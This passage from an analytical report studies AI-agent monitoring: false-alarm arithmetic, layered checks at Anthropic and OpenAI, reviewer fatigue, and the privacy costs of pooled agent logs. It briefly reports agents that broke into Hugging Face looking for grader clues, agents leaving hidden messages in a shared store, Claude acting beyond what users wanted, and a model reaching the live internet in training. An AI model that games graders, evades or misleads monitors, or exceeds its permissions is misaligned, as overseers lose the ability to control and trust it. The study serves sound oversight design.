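If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, a month's alerts would take about 3,300 hours, which is full-time work for about 20 people. These reviewers would find about one dangerous history in every 1,100 alerts.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help, since catching all ten dangerous histories would raise precision only to 0.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more. For half its alerts to be correct, the monitor could raise only nine false alarms a month, or one for every 1.1 million harmless histories.

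The result depends just as heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows.

| Dangerous histories per 10 million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |

### Why combinations raise more alarms

A cross-domain monitor would probably test each history for many patterns, instead of giving the single verdict assumed so far, because the danger could lie in any combination of domains. Ten domains form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so testing one pattern for each takes 165 tests. If each test wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless histories and the tests are independent, a harmless history has a 0.999¹⁶⁵, or about 85%, chance of passing them all. The monitor would flag the other 15%, which is about 1.5 million histories a month and 500,000 hours of review. Testing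 every larger group as well would raise the number of tests to 1,013 and the share of harmless histories flagged to 64%.

In practice, the tests' false alarms would overlap. If all 165 tests wrongly flagged the same histories, the overall false alarm rate would stay at 0.1%. Many tasks also involve only one or two domains, so most of the patterns couldn't apply to them. The 15% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

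The monitor's designers could make each test stricter, but stricter tests would miss more of the dangerous plans. To keep the total false-positive rate at 0.1%, each independent test could wrongly flag only about one harmless history in 165,000. The designers could instead run fewer tests. Five questions that experts had agreed on in advance, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag about 0.5% of harmless histories. But the monitor would miss any plan that didn't fit one of the five questions.

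### Hackers and terrorists

Computer-security researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to programs that monitor computers for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network with a million log entries and two attempted intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion affected ten entries, so he treated the log as 100,000 events, two of them attempted intrusions.

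If the detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 events, staff would get two real alarms and one false one each day, so about 66% of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, they would get a hundred false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

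He then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, did worst. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the requirement, but in the largest test their detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new.

Those detectors are more than 25 years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's AI monitors would perform, but the arithmetic still applies. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed his base rate and treated all intrusions alike. He also called for more research on how much data a detector should examine before reporting a result.

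That choice would matter for AI agents too. Suppose the 10 million histories come from 100,000 agents, ten of which produced one dangerous history each, and the monitor gives one verdict per agent each month. At the same rates, it would raise nine correct alerts and only 100 false ones, a precision of 8%. But a month of work contains more innocent coincidences than one task does, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher than 0.1%.

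Jonas and Harper argue against searching the whole population's records for signs of terrorism in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They cite the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a 99% accurate system built to find the 19 hijackers of September 2001 would mark about three million Americans as potential terrorists.

They also argue that such a system would have too few past cases to learn from. Credit-card companies train fraud detectors on thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are rare and each is different. Even when retailers can study millions of customers, typically more than 90% of the people they pick as likely buyers don't buy. There are no confirmed examples of cross-domain plans by AI agents.

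Jonas and Harper's main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made soon after the attacks. He searched for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and narrowed the results to 1,200 names, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the names were wrong even though Asher already knew about the attacks. Still, a random list of 1,200 Americans would almost certainly have contained no hijackers, and the police could have investigated 1,200 people. The better objection is that Asher chose his criteria after the attacks, so his list doesn't show that anyone could have made it in time to prevent them.

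Jonas and Harper don't oppose joining records, but they want investigators to start with a known suspect and follow the links to other people. An overseer of AI could do the same by waiting for a sign of trouble, such as an unexplained shortage of a medicine, and then searching the pooled logs for agents that had bought or traded it. This would avoid most false alarms, but the search might come too late to prevent the harm. Taipale (2007), replying to critics of data mining in testimony to the US Senate, argued that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that good design could reconcile privacy with security.

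### Adding a second check

A second, independent check could filter the monitor's alerts before a person reviews them. If it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about eight correct alerts and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%, and human review takes 36 hours instead of 3,300. A third check of the same quality would raise precision to 88%, but the monitor and the checks together would catch only seven of the ten dangerous histories.

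Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for a two-stage check. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode another AI model decides whether to allow its riskier actions. The model first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews that action again with careful reasoning.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use. The second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. This means it kept about 5% of the false alerts and 89% of the correct ones. At those rates, precision in the invented example would rise to about 1.7%, well short of 7.5%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from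 10% to 30%.

The two stages aren't independent either. They read the same user messages and agent commands, and only the final instruction differs, so missing information can mislead both. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A monitor of the hospital group could easily make the same mistake, because a committee had approved every part of the plan.

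Even a small share of errors common to all the checks can invalidate the calculation. Suppose 10% of the false alerts come from legitimate savings programmes that look exactly like dangerous plans in the logs. More checks on the same logs could not remove those 1,000 alerts, so precision could never exceed about 0.9%.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) calls such a lookalike a behavioural twin. It describes a program that searches office computers for unauthorised AI agents. In one test, an agent and its harmless twin ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, so rules based on behaviour alone could only flag both or neither. The program told them apart by checking which outside service each contacted. A useful second check on the hospital group would also need new information, such as the national supply of the medicine or a pharmacist's answer by phone.

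OpenAI now applies this idea to some of its work with a layered monitor. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns inside the model, another AI model reads recent activity, and an investigating agent can then read the whole history. OpenAI says that for sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

### What do real alert counts show?

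In March 2026, OpenAI published figures for an earlier monitor of its internal coding agents. Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from deliberate tests. It raised no alerts at the highest severity level.

If the monitor read at least 20 million trajectories, it raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000. At that rate, 10 million histories would produce about 500 alerts a month, compared with 10,000 in the invented example. A real monitor can therefore raise fairly few alerts, at least on coding. But this count excludes any lower-severity alerts, and agents in medicine or finance might trigger many more.

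The figures don't measure how many cases the monitor missed. A monitor may raise few alerts because it is accurate or because it misses misbehaviour. OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with employees' reports and found that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported, and more. But employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, so the comparison doesn't measure how often both they and the monitor missed something subtle.

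The lack of an alert about a particular history is also weak evidence that the monitor works. In the invented example, only one of the nearly 10 million histories that raise no alert is dangerous, but with the monitor switched off, the rate would still be only ten in 10 million.

Some traffic may not have reached the monitor. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In October, outside testers reported that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found.

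Random checks can help estimate how many dangerous plans a monitor misses. OpenAI now sends a random 5% of the traffic that its first layer doesn't flag to the next layer, because it is still testing whether the first layer recognises unfamiliar misbehaviour. But for very rare plans, even a large sample proves little. Suppose a monitor's operator checks 5% of the 10 million monthly histories, or 500,000, and finds nothing dangerous. The operator can then be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below 3 in 500,000. There could still be up to 60 dangerous histories a month, and even that limit assumes that the check would recognise one.

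OpenAI says false alarms from its monitor prevent it from sending urgent alerts at all hours for every kind of work. Only the training of its most advanced models can trigger an alert at night. Most other work triggers alerts only during office hours, and OpenAI has switched these alerts off for internal coding agents.

Staff can respond quickly where alerts are turned on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September case in which a model in training reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false critical alert would then stop legitimate work if staff didn't dismiss it in time.

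### When is a doubtful alert worth reading?

Low precision can be worth paying for if the possible harm is large enough. A simple rule is to review an alert when:

probability that the alert is correct × avoidable loss > cost of review

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each 20-minute review costs $20. At a precision of 0.09%, the monitor's operator would spend about $22,000 on reviews for every dangerous history the reviewers reach. A serious medicine shortage would almost certainly cost more than that, so on these numbers the operator should pay for all the reviews, at about $200,000 a month, and the low precision isn't a decisive objection to the monitor.

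A more drastic response needs better evidence. Suppose it costs $100,000 to delay a new treatment protocol. At a precision of 0.09%, the delay makes sense only if it could avoid a loss of more than about $110 million. If a good second check raises precision to 7.5%, that figure falls to about $1.3 million.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its signals. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. Waiting might suit a slow plan like the hospital group's, because more evidence would arrive.

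The rule is only as reliable as its estimates. If dangerous plans are a hundred times rarer than the example assumes, the cost of finding each one rises from $22,000 to $2.2 million. Assuming a large enough loss can also justify almost any amount of review. If the loss were $10 trillion, a $20 review would be worthwhile at odds of two in a trillion, which would support reading all 10 million histories at $200 million a month. The rule also assumes that the reviewer has the power and time to prevent the loss.

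### Tired reviewers

The cost rule also assumes that a reviewer who reads a dangerous history will recognise the danger. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer-security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. In the invented example, more than 99.9% of the warnings are false.

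Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. An outside research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise in which Claude asked permission to run commands. During each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

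If the pooled monitor's reviewers did no better than the average tester, its nine correct alerts a month would lead to about one discovery. If only 5% of correct alerts led to a discovery, there would be one about every two months, and each would cost about $440,000, compared with $22,000 if every correct alert led to one.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that automation beats manual approval. The testers weren't risking their own work, and clicking through requests in the middle of a task is very different from spending 20 minutes on an alert. But every tester encountered a dangerous command during the session, whereas the pooled monitor's reviewers would see about 1,100 alerts for each dangerous history, which could make it even harder for them to stay attentive.

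How an alert is presented may also matter. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude's requests to take single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, though it doesn't prove that they review plans more carefully, because they reject plans for many reasons besides danger. A cross-domain monitor would probably do better to send reviewers a few complete cases than thousands of separate warnings.

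### Who pays for a false alarm?

These costs cover only the reviewers' time. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that a false positive takes a security analyst a few minutes but can also interrupt someone who did nothing wrong. It adds that a detector that interrupts people constantly will lose their trust within a day. Harper (2007) raised a more serious version of this concern about searches for terrorists, telling the US Senate that high false-positive rates would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior".

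Honest organisations could expect regular false alerts. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an organisation whose agents complete 1,000 harmless tasks a month has a 63% chance of at least one false alert each month. One with 10,000 tasks should expect about ten a month. If each false alert also costs the organisation $500 in staff time and delays, the total monthly cost rises from $200,000 to about $5.2 million, and the cost of reaching each dangerous history rises from $22,000 to about $580,000. The monitor's operator would pay only for the reviewers, so it might make the monitor more sensitive than if it paid the full cost.

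False alarms would probably affect some groups more than others. Asher searched for Muslims with certain characteristics, so the innocent people on his list were Muslims too. A monitor that looks for unusual combinations would tend to flag organisations that do unusual but legitimate work, such as a charity that treats a rare disease and buys much of the world's supply of one drug.

Most false positives in Claude Code's auto mode cause little disruption. When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The check involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A cross-domain alert is harder to resolve without involving people, because somebody has to ask why they approved the decisions it concerns. A short question to the finance office would barely disrupt an honest hospital group, but a frozen account or a suspended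 protocol could harm its patients.

The operator also needs to correct the record after a reviewer clears an alert. Otherwise the old alert may make the next one look more convincing, even if both came from the same innocent coincidence. In the prescription databases, a mistaken score could similarly follow a patient from one doctor to another.

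## What are the dangers of a central record of everything an AI does?

A monitor would need a large store of records about what AI agents did, even if it raised no false alarms. Such a store exposes information about the people the agents serve, attracts thieves, and gives power to whoever can search it. These dangers are modest when a hospital group combines its own departments' logs, which its managers could already request, but much greater when an AI developer or a government combines logs from many organisations.

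### A log of the people an agent serves

An agent's log also contains information about its users. Kolt's travel agent needs the traveller's passport details, card number and dates to book a holiday, so its log shows when the traveller's home will be empty. The hospital agent's entry for the protocol change gives only the number of patients, but the full text behind it may include their names and diagnoses. A single developer's logs can cover a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* reports that its models have over a billion users a week.

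Facts that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined, which is called the mosaic effect, so deleting the obviously sensitive entries would not be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region has a million people and a log describes a patient who is 43, lives in a certain postal district and takes medicine M. If one person in 80 is that age, one in 100 lives in that district, one in 250 takes M, and the three facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who match is 1,000,000 / (80 × 100 × 250), or 0.5. A patient who matches has about a 60% chance of being the only one. A neighbour who knew these three facts could probably pick out the patient's record and read the rest of it.

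American intelligence agencies have refused public requests for harmless-looking documents because an enemy might combine them with others to uncover secrets. In 2005 the legal scholar David Pozen criticised the courts for accepting such claims too easily. He found that only one court on record had rejected one in over thirty years. A claim that a piece of information might matter in combination with others is almost impossible to disprove. People who want to pool AI logs could use the same argument to justify collecting everything, since any entry might turn out to be part of a plan.

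Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* argues that the mosaic theory should protect citizens too. A large collection of phone records can reveal someone's private life, just as documents that are harmless on their own can together reveal a state secret.

American judges have disagreed about whether a series of police surveillance steps can be a "search" under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, when no single step is one. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, explains that courts traditionally examined each step separately. In 2010 a federal appeals court instead considered 28 days of GPS tracking of a car as a whole and decided that it was a search.

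The Supreme Court decided that case, *United States v. Jones*, on another ground in 2012, but five of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions that supported some version of the mosaic theory. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012) quotes one of them, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who was concerned about combined records that let the government learn people's "political and religious beliefs, sexual habits, and so on".

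The traditional method has the same weakness as sector-by-sector oversight, because it judges each part separately. According to Lawfare, Judge David Sentelle disagreed with his colleagues on the appeals court, arguing that drivers can't expect any privacy on a public road and that any number of zeros still adds up to zero. This is wrong as a claim about information, because facts that are worthless alone can be conclusive together, as in the XOR example. Sentelle was making a claim about legal rights, which may follow different rules, but people want a right to privacy because of what police can learn about them.

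Kerr shares the concern but thinks courts should reject the mosaic theory. Judges would have to decide how many days of tracking are too many, which surveillance methods count together, and whether to combine the work of different officers. He thinks the technology would be obsolete by the time they had answers. He would prefer courts to rule that certain steps are always searches. Just Security replies that a limit can be worth setting even when it is hard to define. For AI logs, Kerr's approach seems more practical, since a regulator could much more easily ban a particular combination of data, such as patients' names with trading accounts, than define how much pooling is too much.

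No rule can completely separate useful inferences from intrusive ones. A monitor that can combine separate records to infer that a hedge is really a bet can also infer that a patient is seriously ill or that a company is planning a takeover.

### Information in the wrong hands

People may object to pooling their data even if nobody ever publishes it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains why in *Privacy in Context* (2010) with her theory of contextual integrity. In her account, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. She describes each movement by five features, and a pooled record would change most of them.

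| Feature | Ordinary prescription | The same prescription in a pooled record |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it concerns | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The doctor | The hospital group's agent |
| Recipient | The pharmacist | A monitor that also reads trades |
| Type of information | One prescription | A prescription joined to contracts and trades |
| Condition | Confidential, for treatment | Open to inspection for signs of danger |

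Nissenbaum judges a new use of information by whether it serves the purposes of the setting, which suggests the best reply to the privacy objection. Patients want their medicine to be available, so a monitor that prevents a shortage serves the purpose of medicine. The only information it needs about them is how many are on M. This defence is much weaker for a record of what millions of people ask an assistant at home.

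European data-protection law turns similar ideas into rules. Purpose limitation bars an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation allows it to hold only the data it needs, and a related rule limits how long it may keep that data. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, treats that time limit as a large part of minimisation.

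A cross-domain monitor conflicts with all these rules. It reuses records that people supplied for treatment or banking, its operator can't know in advance which details will matter, and it needs old entries to detect plans that unfold slowly. A similar conflict ended the Dutch banks' joint monitor. A monitor limited to a short list of agreed questions would be easier to defend, because its operator could justify every field it stored.

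### The order to keep deleted chats

A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers suing the company wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or privacy law required it.

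According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered free users, most paying individuals, small teams, and businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover customers on the large-business and education plans. It also did not affect businesses with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their data.

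OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. It called the order an overreach and appealed. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025 and excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said it would still store a limited set of data from April to September.

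The order therefore lasted less than five months and was narrower at the end than at the start. Maatman and colleagues take this as a sign that courts will adjust such orders if companies document the harm to privacy. But in the meantime, users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit couldn't have their deleted chats removed. Logs kept for safety would carry the same risk, since a court could order an organisation to preserve or disclose them for an unrelated reason. Customers with zero-retention agreements had the most reliable protection, but a monitor looking for a year-long plan couldn't work under such an agreement.

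The publishers also wanted to read the logs. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion chats, and the dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million with identities removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to hand over the whole sample. The court relied on the sample's small size compared with all the logs, the removal of identities, and a protective order that restricts who may read the chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) notes that the district judge thought Magistrate Judge Wang had adequately considered users' privacy.

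### One store, one target

Pooled records are also worth more to a thief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any store of records has a 5% chance each year of being stolen in full. A hospital group that keeps all its records in one store has a 5% chance of losing everything. If it splits them among three stores with independent security, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000, but the chance of losing at least one store's records rises to about 14%. The expected number of stolen records is the same either way. Pooling does more harm because records can reveal more together than they do separately, which is called the mosaic effect. For example, a thief who has only the trades can't tell that the hedge is a bet.

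A single store might well be safer than three if pooling reduced the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The usual argument for this is that one organisation can afford better security than three, but central stores don't always get better security, even when governments run them.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) carried out background checks for most of the federal government. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Applicants for sensitive jobs had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental-health treatment. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them like a password. OPM's inspector general had criticised its security for years.

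The theft endangered even people whose files OPM didn't hold. The CIA kept its officers' records elsewhere, but a thief could compare the stolen State Department records with an American embassy's staff and suspect anyone missing from the records. *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from Beijing as a precaution.

A case from 2024 is a closer comparison, because the hackers reached a system built for surveillance. Since 1994 American law has required phone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials linked to the Chinese state, broke into several of these companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cyber-security agency said that the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics, and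 copied information about surveillance requests that courts had approved. A foreign government could use information about those requests to learn which of its spies the Americans had found. Officials later advised people to use encrypted messages, which the phone companies can't read.

A thief who read a pooled record of AI activity could find passwords, business plans and details of people's health. The most useful part might be the monitor's own alerts and questions, because they could reveal what it looks for. For example, a finance director who learned that the monitor flagged positions above a certain size could split a large position into smaller ones.

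An AI agent might also seek the information in a central record. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for clues about a grader that apparently didn't exist, and they would have learned much more from a real store of alerts.

Agents that could read one another's entries might also use the record to leave messages, as the agents in that incident did in a shared software store. An agent might also write entries to mislead the AI model that reads the record for the monitor. The simplest precaution is to let agents add entries but never read or change them, and to store alerts in a different system. This reduces detection only slightly, as long as the monitor also reads the agents' own notes.

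### Who gets to search?

Someone with legitimate access can do harm without stealing anything. A person who could search the logs of everyone's agents could see what a rival firm is buying, which lawyer a critic has consulted, and which customers are about to leave.

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos" in the US government. It directs agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records as far as the law allows, and to give full access to officials chosen by the president or agency heads. It also calls for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aims are to reduce duplication and detect waste and fraud.

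The aims are reasonable and similar to those of cross-domain monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated improper payments at about $162 billion in the 2024 financial year. Agencies might have stopped some of these payments if they had seen each other's records.

Congress, however, has kept agencies' records apart to protect privacy. It passed the Privacy Act in 1974, soon after Watergate, finding that computers had greatly increased the harm that government records could do to privacy. An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose their record to another agency, but there are exceptions, including one for uses compatible with the reason for collecting the data. Amendments from 1988 require agencies that compare certain databases to sign written agreements and to verify a match independently before cutting someone's benefits.

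The Act might not protect people from a pooled AI log. It covers federal agencies, not AI developers, and it applies to records that an agency looks up by a person's name or other personal identifier. A log that officials searched by agent identifier, such as HG-07, could fall outside it even if the entries contained many patients' names.

Opponents have challenged several of the government's data-sharing projects in court, with mixed results. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In October 2025 a federal judge in California barred the Department of Agriculture from penalising more than twenty states that had refused to hand over records on everyone who received food aid. The department had cited the silos order when it demanded the records,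 but the judge found that the demand probably broke the law on food aid.

In January 2026 the government corrected its account of what had happened at Social Security, telling the court that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results. The agency said it had seen no evidence that the group received any Social Security data. Even so, staff had gained access to the records to find waste and fraud in government, and one had then agreed to help with a dispute about elections.

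Companies have misused their records too. In December 2022 ByteDance, which then owned TikTok, admitted that employees had used the app's data to track journalists while trying to find out who was leaking information to them. It dismissed four people. An AI developer that held its customers' action logs could be tempted to misuse them too, and some of those customers may compete with it.

Outsiders may struggle to learn what a developer can find in its own logs. OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the New York Times and its fellow publishers allege that an OpenAI witness contradicted this in April and that the company had already searched for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI denies misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid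 In News Copyright MDL*, 2026), and a spokesperson calls the claims "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). The publishers stand to gain if the court believes them. It took them two years of litigation to raise the point, which a hospital or a small regulator probably couldn't afford.

It isn't obvious whether the record would be more dangerous if a government or a developer held it. A government can prosecute people, while a developer can cut off their service or copy their plans. People who distrust a developer can choose another one, though this helps little if every developer keeps similar logs. The Fourth Amendment limits what American officials may search, but not what a private company may do with its own records. Officials can demand records from a company or buy them, so leaving the record with a developer doesn't keep it from the government.

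### Searching without a central store

Overseers can reduce these dangers by leaving each log where it is and sending narrow queries to all of them. A monitor could query the hospital group's protocol system for medicines that its agents had moved many more patients onto, and the broker for medicines whose prices affect the group's positions. If the same medicine appeared in both answers, a person would look further. A thief who broke into the monitor would find some queries and short answers instead of a year of records.

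The monitor would find only plans that somebody had thought to ask about. The stores would also need a common name for each medicine. Every question would reveal what the overseer suspected, so a guilty finance director who heard that someone was asking about M could close the position or prepare an excuse.

Cryptography can hide more. In secret sharing, each party splits a number into random pieces and sends them to servers that different organisations run. Suppose the finance office holds a position that covers 300,000 doses of M, while the purchasing office still has to buy only 20,000 doses at the market price. Counting in thousands and keeping only the last three digits of any sum, the calculation could run as follows:

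| | Server A | Server B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the position | 712 | 588 | 1,300, so 300 |
| Pieces of the purchases | 455 | 565 | 1,020, so 20 |
| Position minus purchases | 257 | 23 | 280 |

The result shows that the position covers 280,000 more doses than the group needs to protect, so it is mostly a bet. Each server receives only random-looking numbers, so neither operator can work out the position or the purchases unless the two collude. The finance office could still subtract 280,000 from its own 300,000 and learn how much the purchasing office has to buy. A more careful version would reveal only whether the difference exceeded a limit, but this takes more computing. Another method, homomorphic encryption, calculates directly on encrypted numbers but is usually slow.

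Researchers have already used secret sharing to link government records. In a study published in 2016, Estonian researchers joined more than ten million tax records to about 600,000 education records to find out whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. None of the researchers could see an individual's records.

But a calculation on hidden data can check only what someone programmed it to check. If a clerk had typed 30 instead of 300, nobody could see the entry and notice the mistake. The method also works much better with numbers than with judgements. It could be used to compare the position with the purchases, but not, in practice, to judge whether a low-ranked research project might have replaced M, unless an expert had labelled the project beforehand. Without the research signal, the chance of danger in the earlier three-signal calculation falls from 1.2% to about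 0.25%.

### Taking out the names

A monitor could instead receive records with codes in place of names. If each agent and organisation keeps the same code, the monitor can still match the protocol change to the trade, so detection suffers very little. The American database of share trades still has its customer codes after the dispute over personal data. But codes alone give people very little protection, because a few ordinary facts can identify a patient without a name.

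Heavier redaction gives more protection but can ruin the evidence. The News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million ChatGPT logs that the logs became "unusable". They allege that OpenAI made about 19 billion automatic redactions, which would average roughly 950 per log. OpenAI says its limits on sharing logs protect users. Software that redacted the hospital group's logs as heavily might well remove M's brand name or the maker's name, leaving nothing to connect the protocol to the trade.

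The conflict between privacy and detection is clearest in differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published totals. The noise ensures that changing one participant's data only slightly changes how likely any result is. The change can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.72 and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection.

If differential privacy protects whole organisations and ε is 0.1, the results can raise the odds that a particular hospital group has a dangerous plan by a factor of at most about 1.1. The three independent signals in the earlier example raised those odds by a factor of 125. Allowing that much evidence would require an ε of at least 4.8, which is very weak protection. The noisy totals could still reveal that twenty hospital groups had all moved to one drug, because that pattern doesn't depend on any one group. Differential privacy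 therefore suits harm that builds up across many organisations and is nearly useless for finding a single group's plan.

### Deleting, sealing and auditing

The simplest protection is to delete entries soon after recording them. In the hospital group, the agent changed the protocols on 14 January and traded on 9 March. Suppose it ranked the research proposals in May and the medicine ran short the following January.

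| Logs kept for | What the monitor can still join on 9 March | In May | When the medicine runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The trade alone | The research ranking alone | Nothing |
| 90 days | Protocols and trade | Trade and research ranking | Nothing |
| Six months | Protocols and trade | All three | Nothing |
| Two years | Protocols and trade | All three | All three |

A 30-day limit, the time OpenAI normally takes to remove deleted chats, would hide the plan completely. A better compromise might be to keep results instead of entries. When the agent changed the protocols, the monitor could add M to a short list of medicines whose demand HG-07 had increased, and let the full entry expire. It could then check each later trade against the list. This would catch the hedge in March without storing patient data. However, an investigator who needed the original evidence a year later would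 not have it.

An organisation could also keep full records for years but seal them. It would encrypt the logs and divide the key among, say, a court, a regulator and the hospital group, so that none of them could open the logs alone. A judge would issue a warrant to open them if an overseer had enough evidence. OpenAI's separate store for the preserved chats was similar. Few people could open it, and only for legal purposes, though OpenAI held the keys.

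A sealed record is much more useful after a disaster than before one. The hospital group's reviewers never suspected anything, so nobody would have asked for a warrant. Even an overseer who knew all three signals would have had only a 1.2% chance of being right. American judges issue search warrants on "probable cause", which has no exact percentage but surely requires more than that.

Sealing would work better if access came in stages. An automatic test could run on the encrypted log and report only that one agent had increased demand for a product and also stood to gain from its price. An overseer would then be allowed to question the finance office. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the overseer could see the entries about M, but only a judge could open the rest.

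All these designs also need a record of who searched for what, and why. American experience with foreign-intelligence data suggests that auditing these records can uncover abuse. In 2022 the court that supervises this surveillance described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court knew about these searches because the FBI had recorded them and Justice Department auditors had reviewed them.

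The FBI then required its staff to opt in to searching this data and to seek a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches about Americans fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, although one hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure. The numbers don't show how many useful searches the new rules discouraged. Overseers of AI would also need clear rules about what they may look up, because staff who misread such rules hampered the FBI's search for Mihdhar in 2001.

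Auditing searches of the record has little effect on detection, apart from the few minutes it takes to write down a reason for each search. But the list of searches needs as much protection as the logs themselves. Like the wiretap requests that Salt Typhoon copied, it would show a thief exactly whom the overseers suspected.

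## Should one AI be kept from acting in several domains?

Much of the danger of a central record comes from monitoring an agent that can act in almost any domain. The alternative is to limit the agent to fewer domains. If an agent cannot trade, nobody has to search its logs for suspicious combinations of trades and treatment protocols.

### Ways to limit an agent's reach

The simplest limit is to restrict an agent's permissions, so that a purchasing agent, for example, can open only purchasing tools. This applies the security principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its work requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes least privilege its first principle for agents. It recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, and requiring fresh authorisation for anything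 outside that task.

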